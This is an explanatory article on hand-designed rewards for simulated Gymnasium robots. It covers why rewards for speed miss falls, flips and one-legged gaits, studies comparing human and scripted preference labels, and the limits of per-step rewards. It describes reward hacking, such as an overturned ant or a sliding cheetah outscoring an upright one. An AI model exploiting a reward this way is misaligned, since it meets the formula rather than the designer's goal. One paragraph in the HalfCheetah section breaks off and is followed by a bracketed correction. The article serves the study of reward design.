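# Hand-designed rewards for simulated robots: why they pay for progress and miss falls, flips and abnormal gaits

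## What is a hand-designed reward, and what do the standard walking, hopping and reaching rewards contain?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Engineers use this method to teach simulated robots to walk, hop, run and reach. The program tries motor commands, receives a reward after each one, and shifts towards the commands that brought higher rewards. In most work on simulated robots, the reward is hand-designed, meaning that an engineer writes a formula to compute it from quantities the simulator already tracks, such as the robot's speed, the height of its torso or the distance between its hand and a target.

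A simulated robot's state consists of the positions and velocities of its joints and body parts. At every time step, a policy uses the state to choose an action, usually a list of torques, one per motor. The policy is normally a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. An episode is one run from a starting pose to a finish. Some episodes run until a time limit, often 1000 steps. Others end early because the robot meets a termination condition, such as its torso dropping below a set height.

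Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, a method for teaching robots to walk with fewer falls during training, write it in the usual way:

return = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full weight, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. The best policy is the one with the highest average return across random starting poses and the policy's own random choices. If two ways of moving receive the same rewards at the same times, the reward gives training no basis for favouring either, however different they look to a person.

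The simulator can measure forward speed but not whether a robot "walks properly", so the engineer rewards speed. Speed is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that the program optimises in place of what the designer wants. A proxy can miss events such as a fall, a flip onto the back or a dropped object. Such an event is an omitted event if it matters to the task and no term of the reward registers it. When a policy scores well on the reward as written through behaviour its designer did not want, the result is usually called reward hacking.

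### Dense and sparse rewards

The obvious way to avoid a proxy is to reward only success. The Farama Foundation, which maintains many of the standard test tasks, describes both this option and the more common one in its documentation page *Reach*. The task is for a seven-jointed arm to move its gripper to a random point in space. The sparse reward is −1 at every step on which the gripper is 5 cm or more from the target, and 0 when it is closer. The dense reward is minus the distance to the target in metres, so moving one centimetre closer immediately raises the reward by 0.01.

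The problem with the sparse version is that an untrained arm rarely succeeds. The environment draws the target from a cube 30 cm on a side around the gripper's starting point. A sphere of 5 cm radius fills about 2 per cent of that cube, so a gripper that never moves starts within range of its target in roughly one episode in fifty. In most of the others, an untrained arm receives −1 at every step whether it moves towards the target or away from it.

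Learning from a reward given only for reaching the goal is much harder in walking. Suppose a two-legged robot earned 1 for crossing a line ten metres away and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy sends near-random torques to the joints, so the robot falls almost at once. Thousands of episodes could all return 0, leaving an algorithm that learns by comparing returns with no differences to learn from. A dense reward for speed gives more for a lurch of twenty centimetres than for one of ten, so learning can start.

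In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran the same learning algorithms on two versions of a one-legged hopping robot, one from the Gym library and one from the DeepMind Control suite, a collection of test tasks. In the DeepMind version, a toppled robot earns 0 and stays on the ground until the time limit, which in effect makes the reward sparser. Soft actor-critic, a popular learning algorithm, solved the Gym version but struggled with the DeepMind one. Two algorithms that first learn a model of the robot's physics collected no reward on the DeepMind version. The sparser reward may not fully explain these results, since the DeepMind robot also has an extra joint and other model-based algorithms do manage the task.

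So engineers pay for partial progress, and in doing so they have to decide what counts as progress.

### The Gymnasium robots

Most researchers first meet reward formulas in Gymnasium, an open-source library that gives learning algorithms and test tasks a common interface (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Gymnasium*). Its robots run on MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. The Farama Foundation's overview page for these tasks, *MuJoCo*, lists eleven of them, from a pole balanced on a cart to a humanoid, and recommends version 5, which is the source of the values below.

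In its announcement of version 5, the Farama Foundation dates these robot models to around 2012 and acknowledges that they are not realistic compared with actual robot systems. It estimates that hundreds, if not thousands, of academic papers have used them. Researchers still use them today. For example, Daneshmand and colleagues test their method on three robots, two of which are Gymnasium's HalfCheetah and Ant.

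The walking and hopping formulas draw on a small stock of terms. The forward reward is the distance the torso (or another reference point on the body) moved during the step, divided by the duration of the step, which is simply its speed in metres per second. It turns negative when the robot moves backwards. The control cost is a small penalty on the size of the motor commands: each command lies between −1 and 1, and the formula squares them, adds them up and multiplies the sum by a weight. Below, ‖a‖² stands for that sum of squares. Some robots also get a survival bonus, a constant for each step on which they count as upright. Gymnasium calls it the healthy reward, and by default an unhealthy robot's episode ends on the spot. (Until version 5 a bug paid the bonus on unhealthy steps as well.)

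A termination condition is not a term in the reward formula, but it affects the return. If an episode ends when the robot falls at step 100 of 1000, the robot loses all the reward it could have collected in the remaining 900 steps. Another experiment by Voelcker and colleagues shows how much the desired behaviour can depend on this rule. They used DIAYN, an algorithm that learns a set of distinguishable behaviours without any task reward. Its inventors had reported a variety of dynamic skills on a Hopper with early termination. On the DeepMind version, which has no such rule, the robot moved straight into one fixed pose or another and stayed there.

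### Hopper and Walker2d

Hopper is a flat, two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* gives its reward at each step, with the default weights, as

reward = 1 (if healthy) + speed − 0.001 × ‖a‖²

With three motors, the control cost can never exceed 0.003 per step, so in practice the return comes from staying up and moving to the right. A robot that stands still for a whole episode scores about 1000 points. According to the documentation, the task counts as solved at a return of 3800. A Hopper that stays healthy for all 1000 steps reaches that return at an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second.

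Hopper's health test has three parts, and failing any of them ends the episode:

- The height of the torso must stay above 0.7 m. The robot starts at about 1.25 m.
- The angle of the torso must stay strictly between −0.2 and 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees either way.
- The torso angle, the joint angles and all the velocities must stay strictly between −100 and 100, in radians, metres per second or radians per second as the case may be.

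The tilt limit is tight, so an episode ends within a few steps of the Hopper tipping over, and the robot loses the reward for the remaining steps. Although the stated goal is to make hops, no reward term involves the foot, the ground or time in the air. A shuffle at 2 metres per second therefore earns the same reward as a hop at the same speed and effort.

Walker2d adds a second leg to the same body. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* gives the same formula with the same weights:

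reward = 1 (if healthy) + speed − 0.001 × ‖a‖²

The episode continues only while the torso's height is strictly between 0.8 and 2.0 m and its angle is strictly between −1 and 1 radian (about ±57 degrees). A walker pitched forward by 50 degrees therefore still receives the full bonus, as long as its torso stays above 0.8 m.

The reward has no term that distinguishes the left leg from the right. A walker that hops on one leg and drags the other gets the same reward as one that strides, if speed and effort match. In versions 2 to 4, the model's left foot had a friction of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, but version 5 sets both to 1.9.

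### HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with a front and a back leg. Its goal is to run to the right as fast as possible, and the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* gives it the barest formula of the running robots:

reward = speed − 0.1 × ‖a‖²

Half Cheetah has no survival bonus and no health test. The documentation's only sentence on termination is "The Half Cheetah never terminates." Every episode runs for 1000 steps of 0.05 seconds each, or 50 seconds of simulated time.

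The gap is at least ten years old. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), an early comparison of learning algorithms on such robots, *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016)

[Correction: the paragraph just above breaks off with its title repeated; the next one replaces it.]

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), an early comparison of learning algorithms on simulated robots, used a reward of speed minus 0.05 × ‖a‖² for the same runner, also without a termination condition.

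If a cheetah lands on its back at step 100, its reward for the remaining 900 steps depends only on speed and effort. If it can slide or kick itself along at 2 metres per second, it gets the same reward as an upright runner moving at that speed with the same torques. The standard HalfCheetah task doesn't end an episode when the robot falls, so counting falls requires an added rule. Daneshmand and colleagues, for instance, report falls on HalfCheetah and define a fall as a loss of balance that ends the episode.

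### Ant

Ant is a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions, 75 cm tall and weighing less than a kilogram. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* gives its reward as

reward = 1 (if healthy) + speed − 0.5 × ‖a‖² − 0.0005 × ‖F‖²

The last term is a contact cost. F contains 78 numbers, the external forces and torques on the robot's body parts, and the environment clips each to the range from −1 to 1 before squaring. The term therefore cannot exceed about 0.04 per step, and a violent impact adds no more to it than one that just reaches the limit. In version 4 the term was off by default.

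The episode ends when any value in the state is no longer finite, or when the torso drops below 0.2 m or rises above 1.0 m. Neither test checks orientation, although the simulator tracks it and the policy receives it as an input. An ant on its back therefore counts as healthy as long as its torso stays within that range.

With the default weights, an overturned ant that lies still and sends no motor commands earns at least 0.96 per step. An upright ant that walks at half a metre per second with all eight motors at half their maximum loses 1.0 to the control cost and earns at most 0.5, about half as much. Faster or more economical walking can earn more than lying still, so lying still is not the best policy. But while the ant is still learning a good gait, lying still can earn more than walking.

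The stock health test ignores the torso's orientation, so researchers who need to detect flips have written their own tests. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses the ant in a maze, marks the ant as dead if its torso is below 0.2 m or the torso's upward axis points below the horizontal, on the grounds that a flipped ant cannot recover. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) ends the episode only after the robot has been upside down for one second.

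Designers choose the weights by judgement. In the 2016 benchmark, the ant received a constant 0.2 per step instead of 1, and a small penalty for sideways and vertical speed that is absent from the current formula. The Farama Foundation advises users who load other four-legged robots into the Ant task to start with a control-cost weight of 0 and raise it as needed. Its examples use 0.001 for one commercial robot and 0.05 for another, compared with the default of 0.5, and a different range of healthy heights for each.

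### Reacher

Reacher is a two-jointed arm in a plane, fixed at one end, whose free end should come close to a random target. It cannot fall, and its reward has no survival bonus. The Farama Foundation's *Reacher* gives

reward = −distance to target − 0.1 × ‖a‖²

The distance and torque terms in the reaching reward are zero at best, so the arm learns to minimise a penalty. Full torque on both joints is penalised by 0.2, as much as being 20 cm from the target. The episode always lasts 50 steps. The reward penalises distance at each step, but not collisions on the way or the fingertip's speed on arrival. Rewards for grasping and lifting usually build on the same distance term and add further stages.

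### What each reward registers

The last column follows from the documented terms and health tests. An event can still change the return indirectly, for example by slowing the robot down.

| Robot | What the reward pays for or charges | Events that end the episode early | Events that nothing registers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Staying healthy, forward speed; small charge for effort | Torso at or below 0.7 m; tilt of 0.2 rad or more; another state value at or beyond ±100 | Shuffling instead of hopping; collisions |
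| Walker2d | Staying healthy, forward speed; small charge for effort | Torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m; tilt of 1 rad or more | One-legged gait; dragged leg; collisions |
| HalfCheetah | Forward speed; charge for effort | None | Fall; flip; abnormal gait; collisions |
| Ant | Staying healthy, forward speed; charges for effort and, faintly, for contact forces | Torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m; non-finite state value | Flip with the torso in the healthy range; gait that leaves a leg unused |
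| Reacher | Closeness to the target; charge for effort | None | Collisions; a fast or rough arrival |

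## How do we know that these rewards disagree with human judgement about falls and flips?

A reward formula shows which events it leaves out, but not whether leaving them out changes how movements are ranked. If robots that fell always covered less ground than robots that stayed up, a reward for speed would still rank the falls last. The direct test is to ask a person which of two recorded movements is better, then check whether that movement also has the higher total reward.

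*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) mainly presents a neural network that learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of video clips of hopping, walking, maze-running and grasping robots. It also compares those choices with the ones made by a program that followed the hand-designed reward.

### Human labels and scripted labels

Kim and colleagues took their recordings from two public collections, D4RL and Robomimic. The Hopper and Walker2d recordings came from partly trained policies, and some datasets also included recordings from expert policies. The ant recordings came from a policy trained to reach a goal in a maze. For the grasping tasks, human operators steered a simulated arm to lift a cube or put a drinks can in a bin.

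The researchers drew random pairs of segments from each dataset. Each segment was 100 time steps long, shown as a three-second video. A judge watched both and chose the one that did more to achieve the robot's objective, or marked them as equal. The judges compared 100 pairs for the medium mazes and 1000 for the large ones. For Hopper and Walker2d, they compared 500 pairs from partly trained policies and 100 from the mixtures with expert recordings. For the arm, they compared 100 pairs from one skilled operator and 500 from six operators of varying skill.

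The program that chose by the reward is known as a scripted teacher. Its rule is

chosen segment = argmaxᵢ Σₜ r(sₜⁱ, aₜⁱ), with t running from 1 to 100

Here i is the number of the segment (0 or 1), sₜⁱ and aₜⁱ are the robot's state and action at step t of that segment, and r is the hand-designed reward. The rule adds up each segment's rewards, weighting every step equally, and picks the segment with the larger sum, whether the margin is 0.01 or 100.

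The Hopper and Walker2d rewards in these datasets have the same terms as Gymnasium's. If both robots count as healthy for all 100 steps, the survival bonus adds the same amount to each sum, and the control cost is usually tiny. The remaining term is speed, which adds up over equal time steps to a value proportional to distance, so in most such pairs the scripted teacher picks the robot that travelled further.

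### The instructions and the pictured disagreements

Kim and colleagues gave the judges a short written instruction for each kind of robot:

- **Ant in a maze.** The ant should reach the goal as soon as possible without wandering or falling. A segment ranks lower if the ant has fallen, hovers or moves away from the goal, even if it is closer to the goal than the other ant.
- **Hopper.** The robot should move as far to the right as possible at a low energy cost. An unsteady landing lowers the rank even if the robot travelled further.
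- **Walker2d.** The goal is the same as for Hopper. A walker that is about to fall, slips or uses only one leg ranks lower even if it travelled further.
- **Grasping arm.** Catching the object comes first, and then lifting it or moving it to the bin.

If two segments were nearly tied, the judge chose between them by how far the robot had moved or, for the arm, how far the object had moved.

The paper illustrates two pairs of segments in which the person and the scripted teacher disagreed over a fall or a flip. In one, from a large maze, the scripted teacher chose the segment in which the ant had flipped over but was closer to the goal, while the person chose the other segment. In the second, from Walker2d, the scripted teacher disregarded a fall, a choice Kim and colleagues call "very myopic". In a third pair, also from a maze, the person took into account the direction the ant was heading,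 and the scripted teacher did not.

They argue that the disagreement arises because the "hand-designed task reward does not contain all task-relevant information". They say people weigh several objectives at once when they compare two clips, while the scripted teacher uses only the summed reward.

Kim and colleagues also chart how often the human and scripted labels agreed on each task. They describe disagreement as "quite high across all tasks", but their text gives no percentages and does not separate the disagreements by cause. A disagreement over a fall therefore counts the same as one over direction.

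### How much weight the study can bear

The researchers were the judges. Kim and colleagues argue that crowdsourced labels can be noisy and that judging robot control takes people who know the tasks. But the judges also knew what the project was about, and Kim and colleagues do not report how often two judges agreed.

The instructions are a bigger problem, because judges were told to mark down an unsteady hopper "even if the distance traveled" was longer. The scripted teacher compares robots almost entirely by distance, so a judge who followed the instructions had to disagree with it whenever the unsteady robot got further. The study therefore cannot show that people would object to such a robot unprompted.

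The instructions did not determine how often such pairs occur, because the researchers drew the segments at random from recordings that other people had made for other purposes. If fallen robots had always travelled less far, the instruction to mark down falls would have produced no disagreement. The two pictured pairs show that the conflict does occur in ordinary data, but they were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common it is.

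The reported labelling times also seem too short for the number of pairs. Kim and colleagues report at most ten minutes of labelling for most datasets, including those with 500 pairs. That is at most 1.2 seconds per pair, less than the running time of a single clip. Either the judges did not watch the clips in full at normal speed or one of the figures is wrong.

The flipped ant example is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues describe the maze reward as sparse, meaning it is zero unless the ant is within a fixed distance of the goal. If both ants were still outside that distance, their rewards would each sum to zero, and the scripted teacher would have no basis for choosing between them. Yet they say the teacher chose the flipped ant because it was closer to the goal. Perhaps that ant was within the fixed distance, or perhaps the scripted labels came from a different reward that counts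 distance at every step. The walker example is better evidence about the standard walking formulas because it avoids this problem: the walker is rewarded for speed at every step.

Training results offer some indirect evidence that scripted labels differ from human ones. When Kim and colleagues trained Hopper and Walker2d with a simple learned reward, the average score was 79.6 with scripted labels and 62.4 with human ones. However, they computed these scores from the hand-designed reward, which favours labels made from that same reward. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports the opposite for one of the methods it tested, which did significantly worse with scripted labels than with human ones. It concludes that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

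### Labels from a crowd

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) recruited 2033 people through a crowdsourcing platform and had 50 of them judge each pair of clips, so the researchers were not grading their own test. The clips showed the two-legged walker from the DeepMind Control suite trying to stand, walk or run. Participants read a description of success at the task, then chose one clip, called the two equal or said they could not tell. The majority answer became the human label. The synthetic label came from applying the rule used by Kim and colleagues' scripted teacher to the suite's own reward for each task.

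The cleanest comparison comes from the first of ten rounds of labelling, when the robot had not yet learned any task and its movements were mostly unstructured. The crowd judged the same 200 pairs once for each of the three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues dropped 27 pairs that people could not label. On the rest, the human and synthetic labels matched 71 per cent of the time for standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running.

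The 42 per cent of mismatches for running is an upper limit on how often the crowd and the reward favoured opposite clips. The crowd sometimes called two clips equal, which the synthetic labeller never did, and each of those pairs counts as a mismatch. People also disagreed with one another, which limits how closely any reward could match their judgement. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several judges, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, a level the researchers class as moderate.

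The figures also don't measure disagreement about falls, because Metcalf and colleagues do not sort the mismatches by cause, and a reward for standing must in some way register whether the robot is upright. The crowd also missed the difference between walking and running. The walker trained on its labels for walking learned to run instead, with both feet off the ground at one moment.

Metcalf and colleagues take a more favourable view of synthetic labels than Kim and colleagues. They consider synthetic labels a good stand-in for human labels under some circumstances, and think this justifies using synthetic labellers to develop new algorithms. Their main evidence is that robots trained on either kind of label performed almost equally well until the last round of labelling. After that round, robots learning to stand from synthetic labels reached 96 per cent of the return of robots trained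 directly on the hand-designed reward, compared with 61 per cent for those learning from the crowd's labels.

But return here means the sum of the hand-designed reward. If the crowd had noticed a fault that the reward leaves out, and the robot had learned to avoid it by moving more slowly, its return would have been lower. The result therefore shows that synthetic labels work well for recovering the reward that generated them, but it gives little evidence about whether that reward is the right one.

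*Uni-RLHF* (2024) provides larger, crowdsourced datasets of human labels, a platform for collecting several types of human feedback, and a set of baseline learning algorithms. These resources are for training on human labels instead of scripted ones, and they don't test how often the two agree. According to the paper, the number of annotators and the experimental set-up can change the final performance considerably.

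### Pairs on which people hardly differ

When two clips differ only subtly, people can disagree about which is better. Another approach is to compare two outcomes so different that almost everyone would rank them the same way. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* for rewards that researchers had used to train self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten in detail, in most cases with help from the original researchers.

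Their test compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Knox and colleagues assume that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car. They could estimate the return of both trips for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which the researchers say real-world safety standards should not be applied to.)

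A reward that penalizes collisions still fails this test if the penalty is smaller than what the car earns during the first half of the trip. The test therefore catches events that have too little weight as well as events that are missing. Knox and colleagues treat a missing quantity as a warning sign, but a wrong ordering proves that the reward is flawed, although it does not by itself show how seriously.

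A reward can also rank all the outcomes correctly and still encourage far too much risk. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A person would rank these outcomes in the same order. But a car that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked.

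Knox and colleagues measure this tolerance by finding the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

With the returns from the example, p is 5/6, so driving has the higher expected return whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six. Knox and colleagues converted this threshold for each of the nine published rewards into kilometres per collision and compared it with rough estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would still score better than not driving for a car that crashed 2000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

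The same kind of test can be run on the standard robots without human labels. An overturned ant that lies still can earn more reward than an upright one that walks slowly, and a scripted teacher would then pick the overturned ant. It would also pick a HalfCheetah sliding on its back over an upright one that runs slightly slower with the same motor commands.

These constructed pairs prove that the formulas can rank a flipped robot above an upright one, regardless of how judges are instructed. They do not show how often such pairs arise during training.

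### Measuring the degree of agreement

A single wrong ordering shows that a reward has a flaw, but a designer choosing between two imperfect rewards needs to know which is closer to human judgement. Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. It compares a person's rankings of pairs with those implied by a reward and its discount factor:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

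P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). If a reward ranks 75 of 100 pairs as the person does and reverses the other 25, the coefficient is 0.5. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses it in the same form.

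Treating ties separately matters for results like those of Metcalf and colleagues, where the crowd's and the reward's labels for running matched in 58 per cent of pairs. If the crowd had ranked all the other pairs the opposite way from the reward, the coefficient would be 0.16. If the crowd had called them all equal, it would be 0.76. The same matching rate could therefore mean that the reward's ranking is barely better than chance or that it never conflicts with a preference the crowd stated.

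Muslimani and colleagues define the coefficient for trajectories whose starting states come from the same distribution. Randomly drawn segments, such as those Kim and colleagues used, can begin in very different situations. One walker may already be losing its balance at the first frame while the other is in mid-stride. A judge who prefers the steady walker is then partly judging how the clips began rather than what the robots did in them.

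To test whether the coefficient helps designers, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to select reward functions for a small test task, Hungry-Thirsty. Showing the coefficient alongside the reward functions, rather than the reward functions alone, raised the success rate in picking rewards that led to good policies by 41 per cent. It also reduced perceived mental workload by a factor of 1.5, and 82 per cent of participants preferred to have it. The study supports the coefficient as a design aid, though the sample was small. It did not measure how well any locomotion reward agrees with human judgement, because the task involved no walking robot.

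For falls and flips, the choice of pairs can matter more than the formula, because the coefficient gives every pair equal weight, however serious the mistake. Suppose a person ranks 100 pairs of walking clips, and five of the pairs include a fall. If the reward disagrees with the person on those five pairs and agrees on the other 95, the coefficient is 0.9, which looks like close agreement even though the reward misranked every pair with a fall. Random sampling hides this problem if falls are rare in the recordings, so to measure it, a designer has to look for pairs that contain falls and score them separately.

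## Why does a sum of per-step rewards miss a fall?

A hand-designed reward can rank a falling robot above a steady one for four different reasons:

- No term in the formula registers the fall.
- A term registers the fall but takes away less than the robot earns from the speed that caused it.
- The fall costs the robot reward only later, after the judged segment has ended or so far ahead that discounting shrinks the loss.
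- The event depends on what the robot did earlier, and the formula uses only the current state and action.

A reward can have several of these faults at once, and each needs a different fix. For example, increasing the weights on existing terms doesn't help when the reward has no term for the event.

### Events that no term registers

If no term in the reward measures an event, the event can change the reward only by changing the quantities that the terms do measure. HalfCheetah's reward depends only on forward speed and motor commands, so a HalfCheetah sliding on its back earns the same total as an upright runner with the same speed and commands. This holds for any number of steps, any weights and any discount factor.

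The information needed to detect a fall is usually available. The first two numbers in the Farama Foundation's list of Hopper's observations are the height and angle of the torso, so an engineer could easily add a penalty for falling. Part of the difficulty is deciding how large the penalty should be. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, quote an earlier paper on how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure" on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

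Engineers often handle falls outside the reward formula. In *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies*, DeFazio and Zhang (2021) trained a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. Their basic walking reward is the distance moved forward during each step minus a small penalty for energy use. It has no term for posture, but the episode ends if the robot loses its balance, touches the ground with anything other than a foot, or its body drops below 0.26 m.

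### Events that speed outweighs

The total reward can rise despite an event such as a fall if the movement that causes the event adds more to the speed term than the event takes from another term. Hopper's documentation describes a setting that keeps the episode running after a fall. With that setting, a fallen Hopper loses only the survival bonus of 1 per step. If it slides along at 2.5 metres per second, it earns about 2.5 per step, while an upright Hopper moving at 1 metre per second earns about 2.

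A larger bonus or a fall penalty could reverse this particular ranking. But a weight sets a fixed exchange rate between speed and safety, and some reasonable preferences have no fixed exchange rate. For example, a designer may want the robot to reach a certain level of safety first and only then to go faster. Suppose that three policies have these average returns, and that the designer requires a survival return of at least 90:

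| Policy | Return from survival | Return from speed |
|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 100 |
| Q | 90 | 110 |
| R | 85 | 130 |

The designer prefers Q to P because both are safe enough and Q is faster, and prefers Q to R because R is not safe enough. If the reward is speed plus w times survival, Q beats P only if 110 + 90w > 100 + 95w, so w must be below 2. Q beats R only if 110 + 90w > 130 + 85w, so w must be above 4, and no weight satisfies both conditions.

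A more complex per-step formula would not help. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. It considers designers who rank policies by several returns at once, and proves that if no weighted sum of the rewards behind those returns reproduces the designer's ranking of all policies, then no Markovian reward does. Apart from trivial cases, this means that no Markovian reward can express the safety threshold above, or a strict priority where no gain in speed makes up for any loss of safety.

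These results concern the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer who cares only about the best policy has a much easier task, because every deterministic policy that does not change over time is optimal under some Markovian reward. They still focus on the full ranking because training rarely finds the best possible policy for a robot, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

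### Costs that come too late

A fall can lose a robot most of its reward and still look like the better choice, as two invented walkers show. Walker A moves steadily at 1 metre per second and earns 2 per step, 1 from the survival bonus and 1 from speed. Walker B lunges at 2 metres per second, earns 3 per step and falls at step 100, which ends its episode. The control cost is small enough to ignore.

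| What counts | Walker A | Walker B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 steps, no discounting | 200 | 300 | B |
| Whole episode of 1000 steps, no discounting | 2000 | 300 | A |
| Whole episode, discount factor 0.99 | about 200 | about 190 | A |
| Whole episode, discount factor 0.98 | about 100 | about 130 | B |

A scripted teacher that compares 100-step segments has only the totals in the first row, so it picks B. With discounting, the totals are:

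A = 2 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) ≈ 2 / (1 − γ)

B = 3 × (1 + γ + … + γ⁹⁹) = 3 × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰) / (1 − γ)

(The expression for A treats the 1000 steps as endless, which makes almost no difference at these discount factors.) B has the higher return when 3 × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰) is greater than 2, which means γ¹⁰⁰ is below 1/3 and γ is below about 0.989.

Skalse and Abate describe discount factors of 0.9 and above as typical, so the threshold lies within the normal range. At 0.99, A's return is only slightly higher than B's. If B fell ten steps later, at step 110, it would have the higher return at 0.99 too. In general, if A earns a per step, and B earns b per step until it falls after T steps, B has the higher return when γᵀ is below 1 − a/b.

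The amount of time a discount factor covers also depends on the length of each step. Hopper's steps last 0.008 seconds, so 100 of them cover 0.8 seconds of simulated time. DeFazio and Zhang's robot chooses an action 24 times a second, so 100 steps last about four seconds. The same discount factor of 0.99 therefore covers about five times as much time for their robot as for Hopper.

#### What the termination condition adds

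Walker B's fall lowers its score only because the termination condition takes away the 1800 points that B could have earned by walking steadily for the remaining 900 steps. If the episode continued and B kept its survival bonus, as a flipped Ant can, B would finish with 1200 points by lying still. If it slid along at 1 metre per second, it would finish with 2100 and beat A.

A robot that ends an episode early loses the reward it could still have earned. A steady walker that falls at step 990 loses only 20 points. A policy that walked steadily for 900 steps and lunged for the last 100 would therefore earn 2100. However, Hopper's standard observations do not include the time, so a policy that relies on them could not time the switch to lunging.

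Ending the episode early can even raise a robot's return if its per-step rewards are negative. The control cost averages 1.33 per step for an Ant that picks each of its eight motor commands at random between −1 and 1, which is more than its survival bonus of 1. Unless the Ant moves forward fast enough to make up the difference, it gets a higher return from a short episode than from a long one.

#### What the judged segment leaves out

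Methods that learn a reward from people's choices have the same problem. Most assume that the probability of a person preferring a segment depends on its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. The scripted teacher is the extreme case because it always prefers the segment with the higher partial return.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares this assumption with one based on regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. A state's value is the return that the best policy would earn from there. If nothing is random, a segment's regret is the value of its starting state minus both the rewards collected and the value of its final state.

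Suppose steady walking is the best available policy, so the starting state is worth 2000. Walker A collects 200 in its segment and ends in a state worth 1800, so its regret is 0. Walker B collects 300 but can earn nothing more, so its regret is 1700. B is therefore better than A by partial return but much worse by regret.

Partial return and regret give the same preferences if nothing is random and both segments start in the same state and finish at the end of an episode. A fall and a steady walk don't meet the last condition, because only the fall ends the episode. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes regret as the better model of real human preferences. In its example, two segments both have a partial return of −2, but its authors suspect most readers would prefer one of them. The evidence is limited, however. Kim and colleagues note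 that the regret model comes from work on simple grid worlds and relies on several assumptions.

If a recording of ordinary walking stops when the robot becomes unhealthy, a segment from it can include the start of a fall but not the main penalty, which is the hundreds of steps of reward that the robot loses. A person watching the clip can infer that loss, but the sum of the segment's rewards doesn't include it.

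This offers another explanation for the scripted teacher's "very myopic" choice of a falling walker, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the hand-designed reward. Over a full episode, the standard Walker2d reward, combined with its termination condition, can still give the steady walker a higher total, so the short segment may explain the choice as much as the reward formula does.

"Myopic" can describe the reward, the segment length or the discounting. Longer segments would reverse the ranking of A and B in the scripted comparison, and a higher discount factor would reverse it in training. Neither change would help with a flipped HalfCheetah that moves as fast as an upright one, because its reward never drops.

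### Events that depend on history

A Markovian reward can register a fall if the state includes the torso's height and angle. History-dependent events, such as several movements in a particular order, are harder to capture. The robot can be in the same state and take the same action in two situations, but the designer wants to reward only one of them because of what came before.

A sum of per-step rewards can fail to discourage hopping on one leg. Suppose a robot gets a reward of x each time its left foot lands and y each time its right foot lands. Ten alternating steps earn 5x + 5y, ten hops on the left foot earn 10x, and ten hops on the right foot earn 10y. The total for alternating is exactly halfway between the other two, so it can never be higher than both. If x and y are equal, all three gaits earn the same. To favour alternation, the reward for each landing has to depend on which foot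 landed before it.

A robot's current posture often partly shows how it is walking. A robot that drags one leg holds it at a different angle from a robot that swings it forward, so a Markovian reward could penalise the angle of a dragged leg. This would discourage some one-legged gaits but would not directly require the feet to alternate.

DeFazio and Zhang give a clearer example, the trot, in which a four-legged robot lifts one diagonal pair of feet and then the other. When all four feet are on the ground, the pair it should lift next depends on which pair it lifted last. If the state doesn't record this, the reward for a correct trot is not Markovian.

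Kim and colleagues found the same problem with backflips. They trained Hopper to do two in a single jump, using 300 human comparisons and a learned reward that takes earlier steps into account. Hopper failed to learn the movement when the learned reward was Markovian, meaning that it depended only on the current step. They explain that the reward has to capture the number of rotations, which can't be determined from a single moment.

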